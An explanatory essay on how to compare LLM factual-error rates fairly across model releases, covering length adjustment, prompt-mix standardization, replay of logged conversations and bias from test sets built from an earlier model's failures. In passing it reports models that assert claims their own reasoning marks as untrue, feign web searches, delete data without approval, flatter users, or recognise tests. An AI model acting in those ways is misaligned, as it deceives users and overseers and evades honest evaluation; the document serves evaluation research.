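An evaluator who has to compare answers of different lengths can estimate the effect of length and subtract it. OpenAI does this for HealthBench, which scores the quality of whole answers against a list of criteria. Long answers have an advantage because they have more chances to meet the criteria. HealthBench does not measure fabrication alone, so its scores illustrate the method but are not evidence about false statements.

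To measure this advantage, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, which control how much a model writes, and fitted a straight line to the results. Changing the length of the same model's answers helps to separate the effect of length from differences in ability. On the main test, the adjustment is 2.99 points for every 500 characters above or below 2,000:

adjusted score = unadjusted score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

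GPT-5 scored 63.1 with answers averaging 2,904 characters. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so GPT-5 loses 2.99 × 904 ÷ 500 = 5.4 points, which leaves 57.7. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, so it loses 13.3 points, which leaves 50.9. GPT-5.1 therefore scores 1.1 points higher than GPT-5 before the adjustment and 6.8 points lower after it.

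Brevity can hide progress in the same way that extra length can imitate it.

| Old model → new model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 2,904 → 4,222 | 63.1 → 64.2 | 57.7 → 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant → GPT-5.3 Instant | 2,208 → 1,724 | 50.8 → 47.9 | 49.6 → 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant → GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1,922 → 1,514 | 50.9 → 52.1 | 51.4 → 55.0 |
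| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,313 → 1,764 | 58.4 → 55.6 | 56.5 → 57.0 |

These figures come from four system cards, including OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

The adjusted results depend on the estimated slope of the line, which is 2.99 points per 500 extra characters. GPT-5.1 scores below GPT-5 if the slope is more than about 0.4, so that reversal is secure unless the line is badly wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol scores above GPT-5.5 only if the slope is more than about 2.55, so an estimate 15% lower would erase the gain.

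The slope also depends on the test. It is 3.92 for the hardest HealthBench questions, 1.47 for the version aimed at clinicians and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. An evaluator can't use the slope from one test on another, and a line fitted to OpenAI's models may not fit other companies' models.

The same method would work for fabrication, but the adjustment would go in the opposite direction, because a longer answer has more chances to contain a false claim. A straight line would also fit poorly, since the share of responses with an error levels off as it approaches 100%. An evaluator could instead run each model at several verbosity settings, plot that share against the number of claims, and compare the models at the same number of claims.

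### Length as part of the product

To measure how many false statements users encounter, an evaluator should count false claims per response at default settings, without adjusting for length, because an adjusted error rate describes hypothetical answers rather than the ones users receive. This count fell by 38% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main.

Even that figure can make a model that gives short answers look more reliable than it is. A user who gets a short answer may ask a follow-up question, and two short answers can contain as many false claims as one long one. Counting false claims per completed task would avoid this. Omissions can also do harm, such as leaving out a dangerous drug interaction, so the evaluator should also report how much of the important information each model gave.

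A test of whether the new model knows more needs to adjust for answer length. The old model's users could have asked for shorter answers, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests that those answers would have contained fewer errors per claim. If the new model's gain disappears when both models write the same amount, the gain comes from a change of style.

To test whether a new model has become better at recognising what it does not know, the evaluator should also ask it for a longer answer and check the claims it adds. If a much larger share of these are false than in the original answer, the model was leaving out details it was likely to get wrong, but if they are just as accurate, it was only being brief.

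Readers can make these distinctions only if developers publish the claim-level rate, the response-level rate and the number of claims per response. OpenAI published all three for GPT-5. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra describes two measures: the response-level rate and how often the model repeats the specific error a user had flagged. Either could fall because the model is more accurate or because it says less. Astra's HealthBench answers were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a large effect of length is less likely, but the two models' answers to the flagged conversations may differ in length.

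## Adjusting for a changing mix of prompts

A company can measure how often its chatbot is wrong in real use by grading a random sample of logged conversations. If it does this before and after an upgrade, the difference between the two error rates can reflect changes in what users ask as well as the change of model. If users start asking harder questions, the logged error rate can rise even though the new model is more accurate.

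Here is an invented example in which every prompt is either easy or hard.

| | Error rate on easy prompts | Error rate on hard prompts | Mix (easy/hard) | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 20% | 90/10 | 3.8% |
| New model | 1.5% | 16% | 70/30 | 5.85% |

The new model's error rate is 25% lower on easy prompts and 20% lower on hard ones. Its overall error rate is still 54% higher than the old model's, because hard prompts now make up 30% of prompts instead of 10%.

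The mix of prompts can shift even if users trust the new model no more than the old one. For example, students return in September and ask for help with coursework. The mix each model receives also depends on how the product routes prompts. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a router in ChatGPT sent prompts to either a fast model or a reasoning model, based partly on the complexity of the conversation, and OpenAI switched users to smaller models once they reached a usage limit. If a company adjusts such a router to send the fast model's hardest prompts to the reasoning model, the fast model's logged error rate will fall without any change to the model.

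These shifts can be as large as the effect of an upgrade. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The median variation while one model was in use was greater than the median change from one model to the next, but for the categories that varied most, the change between models was greater. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of the variation.

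### Direct and indirect standardization

Direct standardization weights both models' error rates on each type of prompt by the same mix. At the old mix, the new model's overall error rate is 90% × 1.5% + 10% × 16% = 2.95%. The same calculation for the old model at the new mix completes the table.

| | Old mix (90/10) | New mix (70/30) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| New model | 2.95% | 5.85% |

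The new model's error rate is 22% lower on the old mix of prompts and 21% lower on the new mix. The old mix suits a user whose own questions haven't changed. A company that wants to know how many errors the upgrade is preventing now can use the new mix, on which the new model makes 1.55 fewer errors per 100 prompts.

The choice of mix matters more when a model improves on some prompts and gets worse on others. If the new model's error rates had been 1% on easy prompts and 24% on hard ones, its overall error rate would have been lower than the old model's at the old mix (3.3% against 3.8%) but higher at the new mix (7.9% against 7.4%). An analyst should therefore publish the rate for each kind of prompt as well as the standardized total.

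Indirect standardization compares the number of errors a model made with the number expected on the same prompts at reference error rates. With the old model's rates as the reference, the expected number for the new model's prompts is 7.4 per 100. The new model made 5.85 per 100, so the ratio is 5.85 ÷ 7.4 = 0.79. This method needs only the new model's total number of errors, which helps if the company has graded too few of that model's answers to estimate a separate rate for each kind of prompt. Hospitals use the same calculation for deaths and call the result, usually multiplied by 100, a standardized mortality ratio.

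The ratio of 0.79 compares the new model fairly with the old one, because the observed and expected errors are for the same prompts. But two such ratios are not comparable, because each depends on a different mix of prompts. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example of two hospitals with identical death rates, 80% for high-risk patients and 20% for low-risk ones. The national rates are 90% and 10%. The hospital where 40% of patients are high-risk gets a ratio of 105, and the one where 30% are high-risk gets 112.

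The same illusion can arise when comparing chatbots. Suppose a third model gets 1% of easy prompts and 18% of hard ones wrong. The ratio of its error rate to the rate expected from the original model on the same mix of prompts is 0.71 if 10% of the prompts are hard and 0.86 if half are. If the share of hard prompts rose, a company tracking this ratio monthly could conclude that an unchanged model was getting worse.

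The size of the distortion depends on how much the two mixes differ and how unevenly the error rates depart from the reference rates. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* examined pairs of neonatal units and found five pairs with very similar case mixes whose ratios differed by more than 20%. According to *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, changing the reference rates can even rank a hospital below one that is plainly worse.

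### Splitting the change into two parts

In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two rates into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates within each group. For each kind of prompt, the calculation is

mix part = (new share − old share) × average of the two error rates

model part = (new error rate − old error rate) × average of the two shares

| | Mix part (percentage points) | Model part (percentage points) |
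|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | (70% − 90%) × 1.75% = −0.35 | (1.5% − 2%) × 80% = −0.40 |
| Hard prompts | (30% − 10%) × 18% = +3.60 | (16% − 20%) × 20% = −0.80 |
| Total | +3.25 | −1.20 |

The two totals add up to the observed rise of 2.05 points. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* describes the mix part as the difference that would have occurred if the shares had changed but the rates within each group had not.

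Kitagawa also developed a three-part version, which *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* describes. The third part is an interaction between the change in mix and the change in rates. In the example, the change in mix adds 3.6 points at the old model's error rates, the change in model removes 0.85 points at the old mix, and the interaction removes another 0.7. The interaction is negative because the error rate fell most, in percentage points, on hard prompts, which became more common. The two-part version divides this 0.7 equally between the mix and the model.

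It is better to report the parts in points than as percentages of the total change. In the example, the mix would account for 159% of the rise and the model for −59%, which few readers would understand. The same problem arose in *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of infant deaths at a maternity centre in Kazakhstan. Mortality fell by 7.56 per 1,000 births between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality at a given birthweight contributed −8.01, and a less favourable mix of birthweights contributed +0.45. The researchers originally attributed about 95% of the improvement to the first part, but withdrew that figure and gave the two numbers instead.

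The split is arithmetic and does not identify causes. People may be asking harder questions because the new model is better at them, in which case the upgrade caused the 3.25 points that the formula attributes to the change in prompt mix.

### Adjusting for many features at once

Real prompts differ in many ways, including topic, language, length, and how recent the facts are. Five features with six values each give 7,776 kinds of prompt, and most of them would have too few graded answers to estimate an error rate.

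Regression is one solution. For each model, the analyst fits a formula that predicts the chance of an error from a prompt's features, then applies both formulas to the same set of prompts and compares the average predictions. If the only feature is whether a prompt is easy or hard, this gives the same 3.8% and 2.95% as direct standardization. The biostatisticians Keiding and Clayton link the modern dominance of regression to a shift from comparing averages for whole populations to comparing people with the same characteristics.

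Nicholl and colleagues combine regression with standardization. They pool data from all hospitals to predict each patient's risk of death, sort the patients into bands by predicted risk, and directly standardize across the bands. About ten bands were enough in their data on 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals. Two of the eight worst hospitals under conventional direct standardization were not among the worst 40 under the new method. An evaluator could sort prompts into bands of predicted error risk in the same way.

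A third option is to weight the prompts. To bring the new model's log back to the old mix, the analyst multiplies each prompt's contribution by

weight = share of such prompts in the old mix ÷ share in the new mix

An easy prompt gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 9/7, and a hard one gets 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 1/3. The weighted error rate is 70% × 9/7 × 1.5% + 30% × 1/3 × 16%, which is again 2.95%.

With many features, the analyst can't count these shares directly but can estimate their ratio with a classifier. The analyst trains it on equal numbers of old and new prompts to predict which period a prompt comes from. If the classifier gives a probability *q* that a prompt is from the old period, the prompt's weight is *q* ÷ (1 − *q*). For an easy prompt in the example, *q* is about 56%, which gives the same weight of 9/7.

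Weighting reduces the effective sample size. Weighting the old model's log to match the new mix would give each hard prompt a weight of 3, because 10 hard prompts out of 100 must represent 30. By a standard approximation, the 100 weighted prompts would carry about as much information as 69 unweighted ones.

A variable can also predict errors well without explaining a change in the error rate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* notes that race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet contribute little to a change in the poverty rate if the population's racial composition hardly changed. Likewise, a model may make many more errors about medicine than about cooking, but this difference can't explain a change in its error rate if the two topics' shares of the prompts stay the same.

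### When adjustment misleads

None of these methods works for prompts that only one model received. If the new model accepts hour-long recordings and the old one didn't, we can't tell from any log how the old model would have handled them. Nicholl and colleagues illustrate the danger with two hospitals, one of which admits no children.

| | Children | Adults | Elderly | Standardized death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
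| Share of patients nationally | 25% | 50% | 25% | |
| Hospital 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Hospital 2 | none treated | 12% | 24% | 12% |

Hospital 2 treats no children, and its death rate is 20% higher than Hospital 1's for both groups that it does treat. Its standardized rate is 20% lower, however, because the calculation counts the missing children as if none had died. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 100% raises Hospital 2's rate to 16%, which is still only 7% higher than Hospital 1's. Leaving children out for both hospitals gives 13.3% for Hospital 1 and 16% for Hospital 2, the correct difference of 20%. An analyst comparing chatbots should likewise standardize only over prompts that both models received, and report results for the rest separately.

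Adjusting for the mix of prompts can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Two prompts labelled "hard legal question" may differ greatly in difficulty. If the new model's users ask harder questions within each label, its adjusted error rate will be too high, and the comparison will understate its improvement over the old model.

An analyst can calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to overturn the result. At the old mix, the new model would lose its advantage only if it got at least 24.5% of the old model's hard prompts wrong, assuming its error rate on easy prompts stayed at 1.5%. That is about one and a half times its 16% error rate on the hard prompts it received. This could happen only if hard prompts had become much easier since the upgrade, which is unlikely if a better model attracts harder questions.

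Difficulty labels can create false progress if they depend on what the models do. Suppose that, of every 100 prompts, 70 are simple, 20 are moderately difficult and 10 are very difficult, and that two models both have error rates of 2%, 10% and 30% on these groups. An analyst labels a prompt hard if the model reasoned about it for more than a minute, and easy otherwise. The old model reasoned that long only about the very difficult prompts, while the new one also did so for the moderately difficult ones. The measured error rate therefore falls from 30% to 17% on hard prompts and from 3.8% to 2% on easy ones, even though the models are equally accurate.

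| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts labelled hard | 10% | 30% |
| Error rate on prompts labelled easy | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Error rate on prompts labelled hard | 30% | 16.7% |
| Overall error rate | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Error rate at the old model's mix | 6.4% | 3.5% |

The new model seems better on both easy and hard prompts, and standardization makes two equal error rates look like a 46% improvement. Labelling prompts as hard because the old model got them wrong is no better, since it gives the new model a built-in advantage. The ChatGPT router's choice of model would also be a poor label, because OpenAI trained the router partly on how often the models' answers were correct. Safer labels come from people who have not seen either model's answers, or from features of the prompt, such as its topic and the date of the facts it concerns.

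Hospitals have had a similar problem with labels. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* describes an English study in which the relationship between patients' risk of death and their other illnesses and type of admission varied between hospitals. Differences in how hospitals recorded illnesses and admitted patients could explain this, without any difference in the quality of care. The paper names two resulting mistakes: the "constant risk fallacy", which is assuming that a recorded risk factor raises the risk equally everywhere, and the "case-mix adjustment fallacy", which is attributing any difference that remains after adjustment to the quality of care.

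A ratio of observed to expected deaths can rise because more patients died or because the adjustment formula predicted fewer deaths. In *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, Mohammed and Stevens (2013) examined an English hospital trust whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 within a year. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately to find out which had changed. The same check would help a company whose adjusted error rate jumps after it changes how it labels prompts.

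The result can also depend on the adjustment formula. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, a systematic review, found only six studies that recalculated death rates with different methods. It repeats another writer's sardonic suggestion that hospitals could try several methods and publish the most favourable result. An adjusted comparison of chatbots is more convincing if it holds up under several reasonable formulas.

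Most patients who die in hospital would have died even with good care, so *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* describes preventable deaths as a weak signal amid a great deal of noise. This problem is less serious for chatbots, because a false statement is a failure by definition, however difficult the question.

### Running both models on the same conversations

A developer can give two models exactly the same prompts, whereas a hospital can't treat another hospital's patients a second time. Comparing the models this way doesn't require difficulty labels, and any unrecorded differences between the prompts affect both models.

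Running both models on a sample of prompts from before the upgrade and another from after it would give all four rates in the earlier table: 3.8%, 2.95%, 7.4% and 5.85%. Kitagawa's two parts can be calculated from these rates. Switching to the new prompts adds 3.6 percentage points for the old model and 2.9 for the new one, an average of 3.25. Switching to the new model removes 0.85 points on the old prompts and 1.55 on the new ones, an average of 1.2.

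OpenAI has built a system that replays real conversations in this way. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Have a grading model check that response for each kind of misbehaviour.
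5. After release, grade the new model's real responses in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues' typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across three releases. When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But in the test on GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change.

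One category, "fabricated facts", covers cases in which a model presents something as true in its answer but indicates in its hidden reasoning that it is untrue. This is much narrower than fabrication in the usual sense, because it excludes every false statement that the model does not identify as untrue in its reasoning.

| | Fabricated facts per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in real use | 267.7 |
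| GPT-5.4, forecast by replaying GPT-5.2's conversations | 127.2 |
| GPT-5.4 in real use | 322.3 |

The forecast implied that the rate would fall by about half, but it rose by a fifth. Neither figure isolates the effect of the model, because the two rates from real use come from different conversations, and the forecast fall compares a simulated rate with GPT-5.2's rate from real use. A fair comparison would replay the same conversations with both models through the same system.

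A forecast can be wrong even if the replay is perfect. In the worked example, replaying the old prompts would correctly give the new model an error rate of 2.95%, but the error rate in the logs after release would be 5.85%, about twice the forecast, because users had changed their questions.

To separate this effect from flaws in the simulation, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Since the model and conversations were the same as in real use, a large gap between the simulated and real rates must come mainly from the simulation. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers suspect this happened mainly because they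 generated the replayed responses with different software from the live product, and they have since corrected the problem.

They then compared GPT-5.4's replays on its own conversations with its replays on GPT-5.2's. Only the conversations differed, so the comparison measures the effect of the mix. The change in mix altered each category's rate by at most a factor of about 2.5, which is smaller than the worst simulation errors but large enough to hide a substantial improvement in a model.

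### The doubtful increase for GPT-5.5

For GPT-5.5's system card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations with the new model and found more fabricated facts than with GPT-5.4. OpenAI doubts this result because it believes that removing identifying information may cause false positives, which may affect the two models differently. The card does not explain how. One possibility is that a model notes in its reasoning that a name substituted for a real one is made up, then uses it in its answer as if it were real.

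The card also reports that GPT-5.4's rates in real use differ from its rates when replayed on the same kinds of conversations, and warns that the estimates are sometimes significantly biased. Comparing two replays cancels out a bias that multiplies both models' rates by the same factor, but not one that differs between the models, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 fabricates more.

By September 2026, OpenAI was using a closely matched version of this design for coding. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, held each conversation fixed, and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra write the final turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. OpenAI chose this method to avoid the confounding that affects rates measured in real use. The test did not measure factual errors, but the same design would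 work for them.

Even with identical prompts, models may behave differently if they recognise a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra still had an advantage when tasks where either model showed such signs were left out. Recognition seems to be less of a problem in ordinary chat. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

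Outside researchers can't see private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The resulting rates were related to those in real use, but the predictions were much worse for six categories linked to tool use and longer tasks, including fabricated facts. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Researchers can therefore use WildChat to test two models on the same prompts, but those prompts don't reflect the mix that people send today.

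### Follow-up questions that replay cannot capture

In a replayed conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier answers, and the user's later messages react to them. Suppose a user asks about a tax allowance, gets a vague answer from the old model, and then asks for the exact amount. Replay gives the new model the second question, even though it might have stated the amount in its first answer, correctly or not. The conversation may also contain an earlier mistake by the old model, which the new model has to notice and correct, whereas in real use it would face its own mistakes.

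The new model's answers also prompt questions that the old logs don't contain. A user who gets a good explanation of a diagnosis may go on to ask about drug doses, where errors are more likely and more harmful. Williams and colleagues simulated only one response per conversation, because simulating several had not noticeably improved their forecasts in early experiments. Those forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour rather than factual errors in general, so follow-up questions may matter more for a test of factual reliability.

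A live experiment can capture these effects. The company randomly assigns users to the old or the new model over the same period and grades a sample of each group's conversations. The groups start with the same mix of people and needs, so any later difference in their questions comes from the model. OpenAI did this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, when it released GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early live tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

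A live experiment measures how many false statements users encounter, including those prompted by new follow-up questions. Replay is better for testing whether the new model is more accurate on the same questions, because a live experiment also counts errors on any harder questions that the new model leads users to ask.

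## Test prompts chosen because an earlier model failed on them

When errors are rare, graders have to check many correct answers in a random sample of conversations to find each error. Developers therefore often test on prompts that have already led to errors. If those errors came from the model they are about to replace, the comparison unfairly favors the new model.

### OpenAI's three prompt sets

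In 2026, OpenAI measured factual errors in ChatGPT's default models on three sets of prompts: factuality-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions.

OpenAI uses these sets as "a sensitive research signal over time" and warns that they don't show how common errors are in ordinary use. The warning doesn't address whether the sets allow a fair comparison between old and new models.

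The table shows how much lower each new model's error rate was than its baseline's. The March figures are from eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives*, and the May figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026).

| New model | Baseline | Factuality-heavy | User-flagged | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March), with web search | Earlier models | – | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March), without search | Earlier models | – | 9.6% | 19.7% |
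| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 37.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% | About 60% | About 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 30% | About 30% | Over 60% |

The May figures count false claims. The August figures are rounded summaries from the system card, and the 68% in OpenAI's announcement is the response-level figure for high-stakes prompts.

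For two other models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's system cards report factual errors only on flagged conversations. GPT-5.5's gain was much larger per claim than per response. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the specific error a user had flagged, especially at very low reasoning settings. It reported the same pattern for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna against their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

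OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. This benchmark probably measures something else, perhaps how often a model misdescribes its own capabilities, because the roughly threefold gap matches the announcement's separate statement that Astra is three times less likely to do so.

### How two equally reliable models can look different

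Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 prompts and each gets 100 wrong. They share 40 of those errors.

| | New model wrong | New model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Old model right | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose an old model and a new model each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 40 of those prompts are the same. Both have an error rate of 10%, but on a test built from the old model's 100 failures, the new model gets only 40 wrong and looks 60% better. The old model would look 60% better if the test were built from the new model's failures.

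An obvious correction is to rerun the old model on the same 100 prompts, since a model can answer a question wrongly once and correctly the next time. If the old model gets 70 wrong on the second attempt, the new model's 40 errors are still 43% fewer.

Rerunning the old model on these prompts corrects only for luck. Some prompts entered the test because the old model happened to answer them badly, and on average it will do better on them next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

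The remaining gap comes from lasting weaknesses in the old model that the new model doesn't share. Suppose each model gets its hard prompts wrong 70% of the time and always answers the rest correctly. The numbers above then follow if 57 of the 100 test prompts are hard for both models and 43 are hard only for the old one.

| | Hard for both | Hard only for the old model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
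| Prompts in the test | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Old model wrong on the second attempt | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| New model wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The new model has just as many weaknesses of its own, but the test contains no prompts that are hard only for the new model, because the old model never got them wrong. Rerunning the old model repeatedly will not add them.

OpenAI takes its baseline figures from the latest versions of its earlier models, which suggests that it generates new answers instead of reusing the flagged ones. Luck should then explain little of the 37.3% improvement on flagged conversations in May. Lasting weaknesses could explain more, depending on which model users complained about, but OpenAI refers only to "our prior models". If most of the complaints were about GPT-5.3 Instant, the comparison has the full bias. If they were about much older models, the prompts were not chosen for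 either compared model's failures, and the bias is probably smaller.

The bias can also build up over several releases. If a developer refilled the test with the latest model's failures before each release, every new model in the example would look 43% better than the last. Someone who compounded the results of four releases would conclude that errors had fallen by 89%, even though the true error rate had stayed at 10%.

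Counting only repeats of the flagged error makes the bias worse. Suppose that 65 of the old model's 70 errors on the second attempt repeat the original mistake, but only 25 of the new model's 40 do, because the new model often gets the same question wrong in a different way. The new model then appears to make 62% fewer errors instead of 43% fewer. This measure also assumes that the user was right. If a user flagged a true statement and nobody checked, a model that repeats the statement will be counted as repeating an error.

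Using both measures, as OpenAI did for Astra, is still better than using one. If the new model repeats far fewer of the earlier model's errors but the share of its responses with any error barely changes, it has mostly replaced old mistakes with new ones.

### Training on the flagged conversations

Developers can use flagged conversations to fix a model as well as to test it. If a developer trains the new model on them, or on close copies, it may learn the right answers to those prompts without becoming more reliable on others. In the example, if training removed half of the new model's 40 errors, the new model would look 71% better than the rerun old model, but its error rate on prompts nobody had flagged might still be the same.

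OpenAI trains its models partly on information from users, and it does not say in its descriptions of the flagged set whether it excluded those conversations from training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) describes the update as directly reflecting user feedback, but that passage is about tone, relevance and conversational flow, so it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on reports of factual errors.

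OpenAI has been more explicit about a similar problem in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help. For Astra's card, it assembled attacks that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI wrote that the older models' low scores were expected because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models.

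OpenAI took half of its test prompts from an attacker model it had not used to produce the training data, to check whether Astra had learned only to resist familiar attacks. Astra also improved against a different set of attackers that could adapt over several turns. A developer could do the same for factual errors by setting aside half of the flagged conversations before training begins. If the new model improved much more on the half available for training, the difference would show how much of the gain was specific to those prompts.

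### Public tests built to defeat a particular model

Researchers often make a benchmark harder by using a model to choose the questions. They may filter an existing set, discarding the questions the model answers easily, or ask people to keep writing questions until the model fails. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied both approaches in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using language models that are now long outdated.

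The filtering experiments used 18 models and four sets of questions. The researchers trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, then removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They repeated this until few easy questions were left, then tested all 18 models on the rest.

In MNLI, one of the four sets, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. On the version filtered with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%.

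The filtering hurt some models more than others. When the researchers filtered a set with one model, a separately trained model built on the same base usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. This suggests that the bias may be smaller when a new release is a retrained version of its predecessor, since the two are likely to share weaknesses, and larger when the developer starts from a new base.

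Filtering also favoured questions whose answers human annotators disagreed on. Some of these questions may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. A factual test built from an earlier model's failures runs the same risk, because a wrong reference answer makes a correct response count as a failure, and the question is then more likely to be included.

There is less evidence on questions written to make a particular model fail. For ANLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, people wrote the second and third rounds of questions to be ones that a model called RoBERTa-Large would get wrong. Most models scored about as well as random guessing on these questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly lower, so its low score must partly reflect how people chose the questions. Phang and colleagues drew only tentative conclusions from this part of the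 study because it covered just two of the models that question writers had targeted.

SimpleQA has a milder version of this bias, because OpenAI's trainers kept only questions that GPT-4-era models got wrong in at least one of four responses. If errors are independent across responses, a question that the models answer correctly 90% of the time has a 34% chance of passing this filter, and one they answer correctly half the time has a 94% chance. The filter mainly removes questions that those models answered reliably, including any that a later model gets wrong.

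Choosing questions this way probably exaggerates the progress from GPT-4o to later models. It may also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage against Claude models of the same period, since the trainers did not select questions that Claude had failed. A comparison between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini is less affected, because both came out after OpenAI had finalized the questions.

### Ways to correct the comparison

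A developer can remove the bias by collecting failures from both models. Each model then answers the prompts that the other got wrong, and the two results give the true ratio of their error rates:

new model's error rate ÷ old model's error rate = new model's error rate on the old model's failures ÷ old model's error rate on the new model's failures

In the example, both rates on the right are 40%, so the ratio is 1 and neither model is better. Suppose instead that the new model had made only 50 errors in 1,000 prompts, 30 of them shared with the old model's 100. It would get 30% of the old model's failures wrong, while the old model would get 60% of the new model's failures wrong. The ratio is 0.5, which matches the total error counts of 50 and 100. A test on the old model's failures alone would have shown a 70% reduction in errors instead of 50%.

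The formula works because each rate divides the same number of shared errors by one model's own total. It requires that both models' failures come from the same mix of prompts and that users be as likely to flag one model's errors as the other's. OpenAI could have collected reports on two models at once in mid-2026, because it kept GPT-5.3 Instant available to paying users for three months after replacing it. But people who chose to keep the old model may have asked different questions, so assigning users to models at random would be safer.

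Another option is to select prompts on which a third model failed. This model must be equally closely related to the two being compared, which rules out the old model's immediate predecessor. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different models so that the disadvantage doesn't all fall on one. They note that this costs much more and would still tend to select questions with disputed answers. Artificial Analysis tried its AA-Omniscience questions on models from several developers, which should spread the disadvantage similarly.

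A developer with a test built from the old model's failures can add a random sample of the prompts that model got right and weight the results. Suppose the test contains all 100 of the old model's failures and 90 of its 900 successes. Each success had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the result on each sampled success counts ten times.

| | Old model's failures (weight 1) | Sample of its successes (weight 10) | Estimated errors per 1,000 prompts |
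|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 100 | 90 | |
| Old model wrong, second attempt | 70 | 3 | 70 + 30 = 100 |
| New model wrong | 40 | 6 | 40 + 60 = 100 |

The weighted totals correctly show no difference, using 190 prompts instead of 1,000. They are less precise than a full test because each error on a prompt the earlier model answered correctly counts as ten. If the new model had happened to make eight such errors instead of six, its estimated total would have risen from 100 to 120.

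Weighting is harder with user-flagged conversations, because nobody knows how likely a user was to notice and report an error. A convincing but false answer may have almost no chance of entering the set. The developer can instead report results from a random sample alongside the flagged set, for example by replaying representative conversations with both models. If the new model is 60% better on flagged conversations but no better on a random sample large enough to detect a real difference, selection or targeted training is a likely explanation.

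### The case for hard prompts

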